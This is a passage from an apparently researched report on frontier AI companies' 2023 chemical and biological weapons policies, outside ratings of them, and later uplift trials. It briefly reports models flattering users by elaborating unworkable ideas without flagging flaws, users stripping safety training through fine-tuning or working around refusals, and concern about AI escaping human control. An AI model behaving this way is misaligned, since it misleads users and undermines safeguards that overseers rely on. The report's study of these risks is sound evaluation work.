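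Some information may be too dangerous for the public but suitable for a government, and several companies seemed to accept this. Inflection favoured official channels for reporting on models. Microsoft went further and supported a licensing system for the most capable models, in which developers would share information closely with a regulator. Yet Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues found that none of the companies they reviewed did particularly well on sharing information with governments. Some private briefings took place, but a company that keeps its findings from the public has more reason to commit in writing to sharing them with officials.

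## How did outside reviewers rate the policies?

Reviewers who compared the policies in autumn 2023 broadly agreed that Anthropic's was the best, or level with the best, and that Meta's was among the worst. They disagreed most about OpenAI's. The three main reviews give no separate rating for biological or chemical weapons, and a company's overall score doesn't reliably indicate how much it wrote about these weapons.

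### The Leverhulme Centre's review

The most systematic review came out within days of the responses. Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, writing for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, checked six companies' policies against the 42 practices in Emerging Processes. The review left out Inflection, probably because its policy appeared late.

Fifteen people shared the scoring. A company got 2 points for each practice it met, 1 for each it "maybe" met and 0 for each it did not meet, so a perfect score was 84. The reviewers turned the totals into percentages and set a scale of letter grades, with an A for 90% or more, one letter lower for every ten percentage points below that, and an F for under 50%.

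| Company | Score | Grade | Points out of 84 | Where it mainly lost points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 82% | B | 69 | Training data |
| Google DeepMind | 75% | C | 63 | Capability scaling |
| Microsoft | 75% | C | 63 | Capability scaling |
| OpenAI | 74% | C | 62 | Capability scaling |
| Amazon | 58% | E | 49 | Information sharing |
| Meta | 48% | F | 40 | Securing model weights, preventing misuse |

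The reviewers published the percentages and the scale. The letters and points in the table follow from these, assuming every total was a whole number.

Anthropic did particularly well on responsible capability scaling, as the only company with a published policy. It lost points mainly on data, where it had written about its users' data but not its training data. The data section has only four practices, worth 8 points in total, and Anthropic lost 15 points overall, so it must have lost at least 7 in other sections, which the reviewers didn't identify.

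Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI lost points mainly because they had no finished policy on capability scaling. Google DeepMind was still preparing one. OpenAI had announced a team to lead the work but had not made clear whether the policy would include thresholds fixed in advance, extra safeguards at each threshold or preparations for a pause. Microsoft had only pointed to OpenAI's unfinished policy. Microsoft still scored a point higher than OpenAI, probably because the reviewers thought its security was excellent and OpenAI's was slightly weaker than other companies'.

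Amazon's E is harder to explain. The reviewers called its response short and praised the physical security of its data centres. They deducted points for information sharing because Amazon did not mention model cards (short public documents on what a model can do and where it fails), consider sharing more with governments or commit to outside audits. But the three information-sharing practices are worth 6 points in total, and Amazon lost 35. For the other points, at least 29, the reviewers' only explanation was that the response lacked detail.

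The reviewers linked Meta's low score to its open release of models, which rules out many ways of preventing misuse. The two sections where Meta mainly lost points contain 14 of the 42 practices. This scoring is reasonable for chem-bio misuse, but it measures precautions and not how dangerous the model is, so Meta would have lost the same points if Llama 2 had been useless for chemistry.

No company met the practice of preparing for worst-case misuse, which would include a chatbot giving out usable instructions for a nerve agent. Part of the practice is being able to withdraw a model quickly, but even Anthropic's full policy treated withdrawal as a rare last resort.

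Failing this practice cost a company at most 2 points. Failing to explore databases of AI-generated content cost the same.

### How much of the score concerned weapons?

Together, the four practices that mention weapons or biological capabilities are worth 8 points, or 9.5% of the total. A company that failed all four and met the other 38 would get an A, with 76 out of 84 points, or just over 90%.

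Even 9.5% overstates the share, because weapons are only part of what each practice covers:

- **Evaluating models.** The UK Government listed four kinds of risk to test for. Dangerous capabilities are one of the four, and weapons are one of three examples of a dangerous capability. If the 2 points are split evenly, weapons get a sixth of a point.
- **Auditing training data.** Developers should look for five kinds of material, and information about weapons manufacturing comes under one of them. Weapons get 0.4 points.
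- **Filtering prompts and replies.** Building weapons is the only example of a harmful request, so a strict scorer might make all 2 points depend on it. But the example covers weapons of any kind.
- **Sharing information.** Biological capabilities appear here as a reason to keep details private. A company can hardly earn points for this by writing about them.

On this rough reckoning, weapons of every kind account for about 2.6 points out of 84, or 3%.

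A company could also have scored 100% without mentioning biology or chemistry. The UK Government wrote only that the capabilities to test for "could include" help with biological or chemical weapons, so a scorer who followed the text could have given full marks to a company that tested for hacking and deception instead.

The reviewers released a spreadsheet of the marks for each practice with their article. The article gives only totals and a few remarks on individual practices, so it doesn't show, for instance, whether Amazon earned a point for evaluations that did not cover biology.

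The total scores don't reflect what companies wrote about weapons. Microsoft used the word "biosecurity" once and scored slightly higher than OpenAI, which had reported tests in four weapons domains. Amazon wrote nothing about biological or chemical weapons and scored ten percentage points higher than Meta, which had tested for them.

### Problems with the method

The reviewers had at most four days, including a weekend. The government published Emerging Processes on Friday 27 October, and MIRI's commentary quoted their ranking the following Tuesday. They marked six companies on 42 practices, giving 252 marks in total. At least two people assigned or checked each mark, which comes to about 34 judgements per person if they divided the work evenly. That is manageable, but it leaves little time to weigh a vague sentence about a weapons test against everything else a company had published. Ó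 hÉigeartaigh and colleagues called their work a rapid review, asked for criticism, and set up the spreadsheet so that readers could enter different marks and see how the totals changed.

Nine of the fifteen scorers signed the article, and the other six stayed anonymous. Anonymity may have let them score frankly, but readers can't check whether any of them had ties to a company. The group's listed expertise covers AI alignment, forecasting, regulation and the security of language models, but not biosecurity or chemistry. Someone with no background in pathogens can see whether a company mentions testing for them but will struggle to judge whether the test was any good.

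The "maybe" mark is also ambiguous. It could mean that a company had met half of a practice, or that the scorer couldn't tell whether the company had met it. Google DeepMind was planning biosecurity tests but had not yet run them. Meta had run tests but described the findings as "marginal", which nobody could interpret. A scorer might give each company 1 point for evaluations.

The reviewers weighted every practice equally, so sections with more practices counted for more. Security has eight practices, worth 16 points. Identifying AI-generated material has three, worth 6 points, while the single practice that asks companies to test for dangerous capabilities is worth 2. Security's large share is easy to defend, even for biology, because safeguards are of little use once someone has stolen the model. It is harder to see why identifying AI-generated material should count for three times as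 much as testing whether a model can help someone make a weapon. However, the government had not ranked the practices, and any weights the reviewers chose would have been open to dispute.

The scorers assessed the policies as written, so companies could earn marks for intentions and miss marks for work they had done but left out. Anthropic mentioned its 150 hours of biology red teaming in a blog post but not in its response, so a scorer who kept to the response should have ignored that work. OpenAI could take credit for its weapons results because it had copied them into its response from a system card.

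Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues also described the 42 practices as policies that frontier AI companies "should be following", whereas the UK Government had called them a potential menu. The companies seem to have answered nine broad questions, not 42 specific ones, so a practice may be missing from their policies only because nobody had asked about it.

The review's main results still look fairly solid as a judgement of the policies in general. Anthropic finished 6 points ahead of the next company, so a scorer would have to cut its mark from 2 to 0 on three practices to erase the lead. Meta finished 9 points behind Amazon. The order of the three companies in the middle means little, since a one-point change to a single mark would put OpenAI level with the other two.

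### Soares and Gray

Nate Soares and Matthew Gray, in MIRI's commentary, were less interested in whether the companies had covered the government's list than in whether their policies were any good. Soares wrote that he had only skimmed the responses, and filled some gaps with what he knew about the companies. Gray had read them more closely. Their rankings compare with the Leverhulme scores as follows:

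| Company | Leverhulme reviewers | Soares | Gray |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 1 | 1 | 1= |
| OpenAI | 4 | 2 | 1= |
| Google DeepMind | 2= | 3 | 3 |
| Microsoft | 2= | 4 | 4 |
| Amazon | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Meta | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Soares considered Google DeepMind's policy a lot worse than OpenAI's, Amazon's far worse than Microsoft's, and Meta's far worse than Amazon's. He would have given all six an F, though "some get a much higher F grade than others".

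Soares rated Anthropic slightly above OpenAI because its policy suggested that the company took the possibility of ASL-4 models more seriously. Gray thought the two were about equal and expected the comparison to depend on OpenAI's scaling policy, which had not yet appeared. Both gave OpenAI more credit than the Leverhulme scorers had, apparently because they were judging the company's general seriousness about catastrophe. The missing policy was only one part of that judgment, but it affected up to seven practices on the government's list.

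Biological weapons influenced one of these rankings. In an earlier draft, Soares had placed Microsoft above Google DeepMind because Google DeepMind seemed to be steering the discussion towards short-term concerns about bias. Gray replied that Google DeepMind had mentioned a model helping someone "assemble a bioweapon", while Microsoft never raised biological risk. In response, Soares swapped the two companies.

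The evidence for the swap was weaker than Gray thought, since Microsoft did mention biosecurity. Gray's conclusion still seems right, because Google DeepMind's plans for biosecurity tests seem to have been further along. But a few words in brackets could move a company up a place, which shows how little material the reviewers had on the subject.

Gray also criticized Google DeepMind's passage on monitoring AlphaFold. The company described using records of activity to count the benefits to researchers, but Gray pointed out that the relevant kind of monitoring would check whether anyone was generating proteins that could harm people. AlphaFold predicts structures and doesn't plan attacks, so the immediate danger was probably small. The objection would be much more serious for a tool that designs new proteins.

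### The missing independent assessment

Soares found that the government's request left out independent risk assessments, and he proposed that a panel of actuaries, who calculate risks for insurers, provide them. The panel would estimate the danger each major developer posed separately from the benefits it offered, and governments could use the estimates to decide whether to let the developer continue. In a purer version of the scheme, a company would pay the people it endangered something like an insurance premium, in proportion to the risk.

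For biological weapons, the actuaries would have to estimate how many people might attempt an attack, how much a model would raise their chance of success, and how many people a successful attack would kill. They would have very few past attacks to work from. The companies' 2023 statements would not have helped much, because "marginal" and "minimal" do not give a probability, and the chance of a working weapon cannot be worked out from the several hours of research time that OpenAI reported saving. The estimates would have been very uncertain, but the companies were making the same judgement every time they released a model, without publishing a figure that anyone could challenge.

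Soares also asked what would happen if a developer's tests showed that it could not safely continue and smaller research groups were not far behind. The government had not published an answer. If OpenAI had found that a new model gave real help with a pathogen and held it back, another group might have trained a similar model and released the weights within a year or two. A policy that binds one company would only delay the danger, so governments would need a plan for using the extra time, such as tightening controls on the sale of synthetic DNA.

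He was mostly worried about AI systems smarter than people escaping human control, so his ranking is little help in judging how well the policies address weapons. He thought that filtering dangerous training data was fine but "pretty minor", and doubted that monitoring for misuse did much against the dangers he had in mind. Both measures look more valuable to someone mainly worried about terrorists using chatbots.

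### Mowshowitz's verdicts

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, published *On Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* some weeks after the summit. He reproduced the Leverhulme scores but mistook them for the UK government's own grades.

Mowshowitz accepted the Leverhulme order except that he thought OpenAI had the second-best policies by a substantial margin, partly because it had spent more than six months evaluating and adjusting GPT-4 before releasing it. He thought Google DeepMind had written some good things that were not concrete, and he liked its plan to watch for models that did unexpectedly well during training. He thought Amazon and Microsoft had treated the matter as someone else's job.

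He also reviewed Inflection, which neither the Leverhulme scorers nor MIRI had covered. He found no content in its response and grouped it with Meta as a company that had no intention of acting responsibly. On biology, this seems too harsh, because Inflection had at least begun to look into biosecurity.

Most of his criticism of Meta concerned its open release of models. He noted that people could undo the safety training in about two hours, and that Meta would not promise to withhold the weights of a sufficiently capable model. That promise would have been the simplest protection Meta could offer against chemical and biological misuse. Meta could have made it without publishing anything about how weapons work, and without affecting Llama 2 if the weapons findings really were marginal.

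The reviewers mentioned biological weapons only in passing. Mowshowitz thought some of Anthropic's statements implied that Claude was already close to ASL-3 "in its internal state", meaning what the model knew rather than what the public version would reveal. This is a fair reading, given Anthropic's warning about its next generation of models. Readers can learn little about the danger from Anthropic's score of 82%, because the company would have earned the same mark with a model nowhere near the threshold.

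Like Soares, Mowshowitz worried more about losing control of AI than about people misusing it. He criticised Google DeepMind's policy for focusing entirely on misuse, but someone concerned about weapons would consider that focus a strength.

One commenter on the essay agreed that the Leverhulme scores felt inflated, and blamed imprecise practices and scorers who checked whether a company had ticked a box. For example, the commenter said every company got 2 out of 2 for safety research, although some did over a hundred times better than others. Companies could also get the same mark for very different testing, such as a controlled trial with trained volunteers and a few questions about anthrax typed into a chatbot.

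Several critics wanted thresholds that outsiders could check. IAPS, which compared Anthropic's policy with the government's guidance on capability scaling, made this its top recommendation. Mowshowitz reported a further objection from Siméon Campos, founder of the French nonprofit SaferAI, that the policies did not define their thresholds by how likely or how large a harm was. For biology, such a threshold might be a limit on the yearly chance that a model contributes to an attack that kills more than a thousand people.

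### Later ratings

In 2025 SaferAI did its own rating, scoring the safety frameworks of twelve developers on 65 weighted criteria that it adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came top with 34%. SaferAI used a much stricter standard than the Leverhulme review, which had given Anthropic 82%, so the lower score doesn't mean that Anthropic's policy had got worse.

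SaferAI's criteria fall into four groups: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governing the process. These stages of risk management apply to every kind of danger, so biology and chemistry don't get separate scores. A company's threshold for biological weapons counts as evidence of how well it sets thresholds in general. This makes sense for judging a management system, but a company with a careful biology policy and a careless cyberattack policy could get the same score as one with the reverse.

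The most recent grades are in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which was published in July and uses evidence collected up to 3 June. The institute still listed this summer edition as its latest on 2 December 2026. The nonprofit was one of the organisations that commented on Emerging Processes in 2023.

The index covers nine companies. Four of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta) were among the seven that the UK asked for policies in 2023. The index doesn't currently grade the other three (Amazon, Microsoft and Inflection). The remaining five companies it covers are xAI from the US, Mistral from France, and Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek from China. Its reviewers graded six areas, of which risk assessment and safety frameworks are the most relevant to chem-bio misuse.

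| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | D- | F | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | D- |
| xAI | F | D- | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

The differences at the top are small. The overall grades are based on a US-style grade point average in which a C+ is worth 2.3, and OpenAI narrowly missed a C+ with 2.28. Among the four companies that also took part in 2023, Anthropic ranks first and Meta last, as they did in the Leverhulme review. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have swapped places, but only one point separated them in 2023.

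None of the six areas is specific to biology or chemistry, and the relevant evidence is spread across several of them. Risk assessment covers dangerous capability evaluations, how hard testers tried to draw out a model's abilities, and "human uplift trials". Safety frameworks covers thresholds. Current harms covers whether users can remove a model's safeguards by training it further. Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, which screen prompts and replies for dangerous content, count towards existential safety.

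Human uplift trials are one of 37 indicators in the Future of Life Institute's index. With equal weights, they would make up 2.7% of the index, close to the share that weapons had in the Leverhulme score. But the institute let its seven reviewers choose their own weights within each area, so one reviewer may have based a company's risk assessment grade mostly on biology trials, while another may have ignored them. The institute keeps their individual grades confidential. The reviewers are AI researchers and governance experts, and none of their published biographies mentions biosecurity.

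The index's overall grades can hide differences in how much companies test for biological risk, as two editions show. In its *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025), the institute credited Anthropic with the only trials of biological risk that used human participants. OpenAI had run such a trial on GPT-4 by early 2024, so the claim presumably referred to models that were current in 2025. In the next year's edition, OpenAI led on risk assessment because its evaluations were broader and its outside testing more varied, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all got an overall grade of C+.

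The institute's 2026 advice repeats much of what IAPS and Campos wanted in 2023. The institute told Anthropic to replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk, and told OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta to make their thresholds measurable.

FAR.AI, an AI safety research group, tests safeguards rather than policies, but its rating deals more directly with biological and chemical weapons. The leaderboard described in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) ranks models by how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks.

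## Did later testing bear out what the companies reported?

Several of the 2023 responses stated or implied that existing models added little to weapons risk, and that later ones might add a lot. Two studies from January 2024 support the first claim for biology, although neither was large enough to rule out a moderate effect. The second claim looks about half right so far. By 2026, models had greatly improved novices' answers to hard biology questions and had improved people's written plans, but the one large laboratory trial detected no significant gain in novices' practical laboratory work. There is much less evidence on chemical weapons.

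### The models of 2023

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) was the first study, and came from RAND, an American research institute. It describes an exercise in which 15 teams of three people played terrorists planning a biological attack. Some teams had only the internet, and others also had a chatbot. According to DailyAI, the plans made with a chatbot were marginally less viable than the others, and no team came up with a workable plan.

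*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* notes that the difference between the groups had a p-value of 0.64. If chatbots made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this big in 64% of such experiments. RAND concluded that the models available at the time did not measurably change the risk of an attack.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) appeared six days later and tested people working alone. OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group, chosen at random, could use GPT-4 and the internet, while the other half had only the internet. Everyone did five tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat, in a supervised session of up to five hours.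 Outside specialists marked the answers without knowing who had used the model.

On a 10-point scale for accuracy, GPT-4 raised the experts' average by 0.88 and the students' by 0.25. Completeness rose by 0.82 for experts and 0.41 for students. None of these gains was statistically significant. The experts had a special version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students had the public version and spent some of their time trying to get around its refusals. That may explain part of the difference in gains.

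A result is statistically significant when chance alone would rarely produce a result that large. If it falls short, there may be no effect, or the study may have been too small to detect one. OpenAI had about 25 people in each arm, which gives a study only about an even chance of detecting an effect half as large as the usual spread in people's scores. OpenAI also made many comparisons, so it held each to a stricter standard to avoid mistaking chance for a real effect. That standard also makes real effects easier to miss. OpenAI noted that the gain in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested nothing else.

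Most statistical methods are designed to prevent false alarms. OpenAI argued that in safety testing a missed danger may do far more harm than a false alarm, so a result that is "not significant" is weak reassurance.

The study also weakens OpenAI's claim to the UK government that GPT-4 saved its red teamers several hours of research in some cases. In 2024 the company found no evidence that experts or students worked faster with the model. Each task took only 20 to 30 minutes, so nobody could have saved hours, but a large general speed-up should still have been visible.

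Walsh (2024) wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that both studies had such extensive limitations that they were more useful for designing future research than as definitive findings. That is a fair criticism of their estimates of the exact size of the effect. But if the chatbots of 2023 had turned ordinary people into competent planners, 15 teams and 100 volunteers would probably have been enough to show it. The small effects in biology that OpenAI and Meta reported therefore look broadly right.

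### Written plans since 2025

Anthropic has run the longest series of trials on newer models. Its *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (March 2025) reported that novices using Claude 3.7 Sonnet were somewhat better at planning how to acquire a biological weapon, but even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail. Anthropic ran similar trials for the Claude 4 models, released that May, and reported that people with Claude, especially Claude Opus 4, scored much higher and made substantially fewer critical errors than people with only the internet.

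According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), each group had 8 to 10 members, and the accounting firm Deloitte marked the plans. Outside marking is a strength because Anthropic had an interest in the result, but one or two unusually able people can shift the average of a group that small.

By April 2026, Anthropic had moved on to testing people with doctorates. For the Claude Mythos Preview system card, it gave biologists with no weapons expertise 16 hours of working time to write a complete laboratory protocol for a difficult virus. The marking scheme listed 18 possible failures, each of which would have ruined the procedure.

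The 12 biologists who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, against 6.6 for the 10 who used the older Claude Opus 4.6. They also did significantly better than six people with only the internet. But nobody wrote a complete protocol, and the Mythos Preview group's average was well above the 1.8 failures Anthropic had set as its benchmark for notable ability. An earlier group using Claude Opus 4.5 had averaged 5.6 failures, fewer than the group using its successor, Opus 4.6, though the earlier group had four days instead of three.

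Anthropic also had the model attempt the task alone five times, and it averaged 4.0 failures, so the biologists seem to have added little. Someone without a doctorate might get a protocol almost as good, unless it takes an expert to catch the model's remaining mistakes.

A second trial asked ten biologists to use Mythos Preview to plan a biological catastrophe. The graders judged no plan to be both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed. They also noticed that the model sometimes elaborated on a user's unworkable idea without pointing out the flaw.

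Anthropic's red teamers reported that models help most with subjects the user knows least about. One of them cautioned that people are also worst at spotting errors in those subjects. The same problem affects any study that relies on experts' impressions.

An exercise with a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, suggests that AI can now substitute for much specialist knowledge. Anthropic asked five teams, each pairing biologists with experts in using AI, to devise a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two teams included specialists in plant disease, and three had general microbiologists. The teams with specialists scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell which teams those were. The exercise does not measure uplift directly, because the task was defensive, there were only five teams, and none worked without the model.

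The newest trial was too small to settle much. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes how 20 participants planned the reconstruction of a virus using either an early version of Beam or Kimi K3, an existing model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The difference between the groups was not significant, and one extreme result had a large effect on the averages. The developers concluded that neither model offers material uplift to novices. That conclusion is too strong, because comparing two models can show whether one helps more than the other but not how much either helps beyond what the internet already offers.

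### Virology questions

Models have improved most clearly on written questions. The best-known test, the Virology Capabilities Test from the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, asks about practical laboratory problems. Expert virologists average about 22% on it. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of them on questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026). Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 58% in 2026, slightly below its predecessor's 59%.

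The RAND report *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many biology test questions no longer distinguish one model from another. Models' recent gains were mostly on difficult questions that, in theory, matter more for real-world risk.

A model's high scores do not show that a person can make use of it. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helped 57 novices with eight sets of questions and computer tasks. Some participants had several leading models of 2025, and others only the internet. Those with AI did better on seven of the eight sets. They also beat experts without AI on three of the four sets with expert scores available.

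With AI, novices' accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or roughly three and a half times as high. The headline figure of 4.16 is larger because it is a ratio of odds. The improvement is still large, but novices with AI got most of the answers wrong.

The comparison with experts is also less striking than it sounds, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the novices had ample time. In the one set where AI didn't help, the researchers had given every participant the key scientific paper. This suggests that much of AI's benefit comes from helping people find the right information, which is roughly what OpenAI had said about GPT-4 in 2023.

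Models working alone often did better than novices using them, so the novices were not getting full use of the AI. Nearly 90% of participants with AI access showed no sign of difficulty getting past safeguards.

The UK's AI Security Institute (called the AI Safety Institute until 2025) also found uneven progress. Models had become better at answering biology questions but still struggled to complete a design task from start to finish, according to EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026). The head of MI5, the security service, warned that October that AI could change the threat from biological weapons. He was describing a possibility, much as ministers did before Bletchley.

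### A trial in the laboratory

The best evidence on practical work comes from the research group Active Site's study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Its 153 participants had very little laboratory experience. They had eight weeks in a Massachusetts laboratory, working four hours a day on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless stand-ins. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to a group with the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the developers' safety filters off, and 76 to a group with only the internet.

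Participants received no instructions beyond the goal of each task, and staff gave them no technical help. The people judging the results did not know who had used AI. The researchers had registered in advance that their main measure would be completion of the three core tasks, so they could not choose a more flattering one afterwards.

Four people with AI completed all three core tasks (5.2%), as did five people without it (6.6%), a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.759). The group with AI had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks. The clearest gain was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without, but this narrowly missed significance. AI users also got further through the procedures. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more people completed the step with AI than without it.

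So few participants succeeded that the main result is weak evidence about small or moderate effects. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* explains that one or two lucky participants could have changed the result. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Both turned out to be about 6%, so the trial lost most of its statistical power. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

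Hong and colleagues combined results from all the tasks in a statistical model. Their best estimate was that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The range includes a slight disadvantage and a large advantage, but it makes the dramatic effects some people feared unlikely for the AI models of mid-2025. This analysis came after the main result, so it deserves less weight than a measure chosen in advance.

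Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Over the weeks, those with AI became less convinced that it was helping, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Participants who used AI more did no better on the cell task than those who used it less, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image.

The outcome surprised many specialists. Biologists and skilled forecasters had predicted success rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it. One of the trial's researchers, writing for METR, reported that several people had lowered their estimates of the current risk as a result.

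### Why written tests and laboratory trials disagree

The results don't contradict each other. Question tests measure only knowledge. A planning trial measures whether someone can combine that knowledge into a coherent written plan, and the graders have to guess how well the plan would work. A model can also help with practical laboratory work, but only if the user asks the right question and recognises a bad answer.

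Completing several tasks is also harder than completing any one of them. A person with a 50% chance of success at each of three independent tasks has a 12.5% chance of completing all three. A written plan may get partial credit for its good sections, but a failed step in the laboratory can end the attempt.

Each kind of test can overstate or understate uplift. Written trials can overstate it because a polished plan may look more workable than it is, or because a model may write down more than a person would. OpenAI said the second reason might explain why answers written with GPT-4 were more complete. Laboratory trials may understate uplift because paid volunteers have less time and motivation than a determined attacker. But the Active Site participants also had some advantages over an attacker, since they had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to find suppliers or hide their work.

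### The case against large uplift, and the reply

Sceptics have a good case, because in the largest and most realistic trial AI did not produce a significant improvement, and about 95% of its users failed. The biologists in Anthropic's trial were far better qualified than the average terrorist, but they still produced protocols that would not have worked. OpenAI found in 2024 that dangerous biological information was already easier to find online than it had expected, yet biological attacks were rare. This fits John Burden's doubt in 2023 that research was the biggest obstacle, and suggests that laboratory access and practical skill matter more.

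SecureBio researchers Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that a lack of practical experience is poor protection, because the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. The Active Site trial gives this some support, since more than half of the participants who had only the internet learned to grow cells, a skill that usually takes a mentor.

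Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), with colleagues from SecureBio and RAND, reanalysed the same trial in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, using the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. In one of the core tasks, participants had to choose the right materials and method before starting the practical work. The original count suggested that 56 people in the AI group had chosen the right materials and that most then failed in the practical work. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used a combination that could have worked, and 12 of those (41%) succeeded.

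Bad advice may therefore have caused many of the failures, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that models released in 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes responsible. As a rough estimate, if all 60 people in the AI group who attempted the task had started with the right materials and method, and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 would have succeeded instead of 12.

That figure is probably too high. The people who made the right choices may also have been the most capable, so the others might have done worse in the lab even with good advice. The figure also covers only one of three core tasks. Still, the reanalysis shows that the trial doesn't measure how much a 2026 model would help, and that such a model is likely to help more than models did in 2025.

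The trial also leaves out people with some training. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the research, suggests that users with university-level biology may benefit more than novices because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. Anthropic's red teamers observed something similar with Mythos 5.1, whose errors tended to go uncorrected when the user did not know how to challenge them. The writer for METR wants researchers to start designing trials with experts now, but admits they will be much harder to run.

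Anthropic went further than the trials in June 2026, when it wrote that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, though it judged that the model fell short of its threshold for help with novel weapons. In July 2023 the company had warned that serious risk might arrive within two to three years, so by its own assessment the forecast was about right. But the assessment depends heavily on expert opinion. In an outside review of the risk assessment for Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR noted that most of Anthropic's case that the model was below the novel-weapons threshold rested on weaknesses that people had observed in the model while red teaming.

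The sceptics are right that nobody has publicly demonstrated large uplift in a laboratory. Their case is weaker for current models, because the only large trial used models from mid-2025. Repeating it with newer models would help more than further argument, but these trials are slow and expensive. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, during which four new frontier models came out. METR's writer suggests running a trial about twice a year.

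### Chemical weapons

The RAND, OpenAI and Active Site studies were all about biology, as were the planning and protocol trials that Anthropic described. The 2023 claims about chemical weapons, such as Meta's "marginal" findings, therefore did not get a comparable check. The main controlled evidence on chemistry came only in July 2026, from Amazon, which had not mentioned chemical weapons in its response to the UK.

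*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, by researchers from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, describes a trial in which 527 non-experts planned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. The 137 participants in the chemical part had taken at least one college course in chemistry or a related subject but had no degree in it. Some had only the internet, some had an unreleased AI model from the start, and some wrote a plan without the model and revised it with the model the next day. Specialists marked the plans without knowing which ones the model had helped with.

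Amazon counted uplift as material only if the model improved the same measure both for people starting from scratch and for people revising a plan. Each gain had to be statistically significant and at least 10% of the scale.

| | Chemical | Biological | Radiological |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plans made with the model | 90 | 94 | 78 |
| Model's instruction rated expert-level | 69% | 19% | 68% |
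| Estimated chance of delivering the weapon | 11% | 7% | 23% |
| Estimated chance of mass casualties | 11% | 2.6% | 21% |
| Material uplift | No | No | Yes |

The percentages describe plans made with the model, so they don't show how much the model improved the plans. Specialists rated the chemical plans more likely to succeed than the biological ones, but that may be because chemical attacks are easier to plan even without the model.

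For chemistry, the model did not improve the science in people's plans, but it did help them revise the operational side, which includes avoiding the police. This gain came close to Amazon's threshold. The rule is strict in that it counts help given only during revision, since that help still benefits an attacker. Nobody carried out the plans, so the estimated chances are informed guesses. Amazon added safeguards where the results were most worrying, chiefly for radiological weapons, and reported that when it repeated the tests, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds.

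Anthropic's evidence on chemistry is much more limited. Two experts in defence against chemical weapons tested Mythos Preview, and their written impressions resembled those of the biologists. Two chemistry experts rated Mythos 5.1 as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0 out of 4, the score for a model that adds nothing useful beyond what a textbook or a simple web search provides.

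## Did the companies do what they had said they would?

Six of the seven companies have published a framework with a threshold for biological or chemical weapons. OpenAI and Anthropic have also brought in stronger safeguards, each when it could no longer rule out that a model had crossed its threshold. But Anthropic's 2023 response was the only one to commit to a pause, and the company dropped that commitment in February 2026.

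### OpenAI's framework

OpenAI published its promised framework on 18 December 2023, less than eight weeks after its response. Axios reported in *OpenAI touts 'scientific approach' to measure catastrophic risk* that the team behind it had only four members. OpenAI would rate each model low, medium, high or critical in several categories, including CBRN, before and after adding safeguards. The company restated in *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* that it would release only models rated medium or below with safeguards, and keep developing only those rated high or below. A model rated high for CBRN if it could help someone with basic training, such as an introductory biology course, create a threat.

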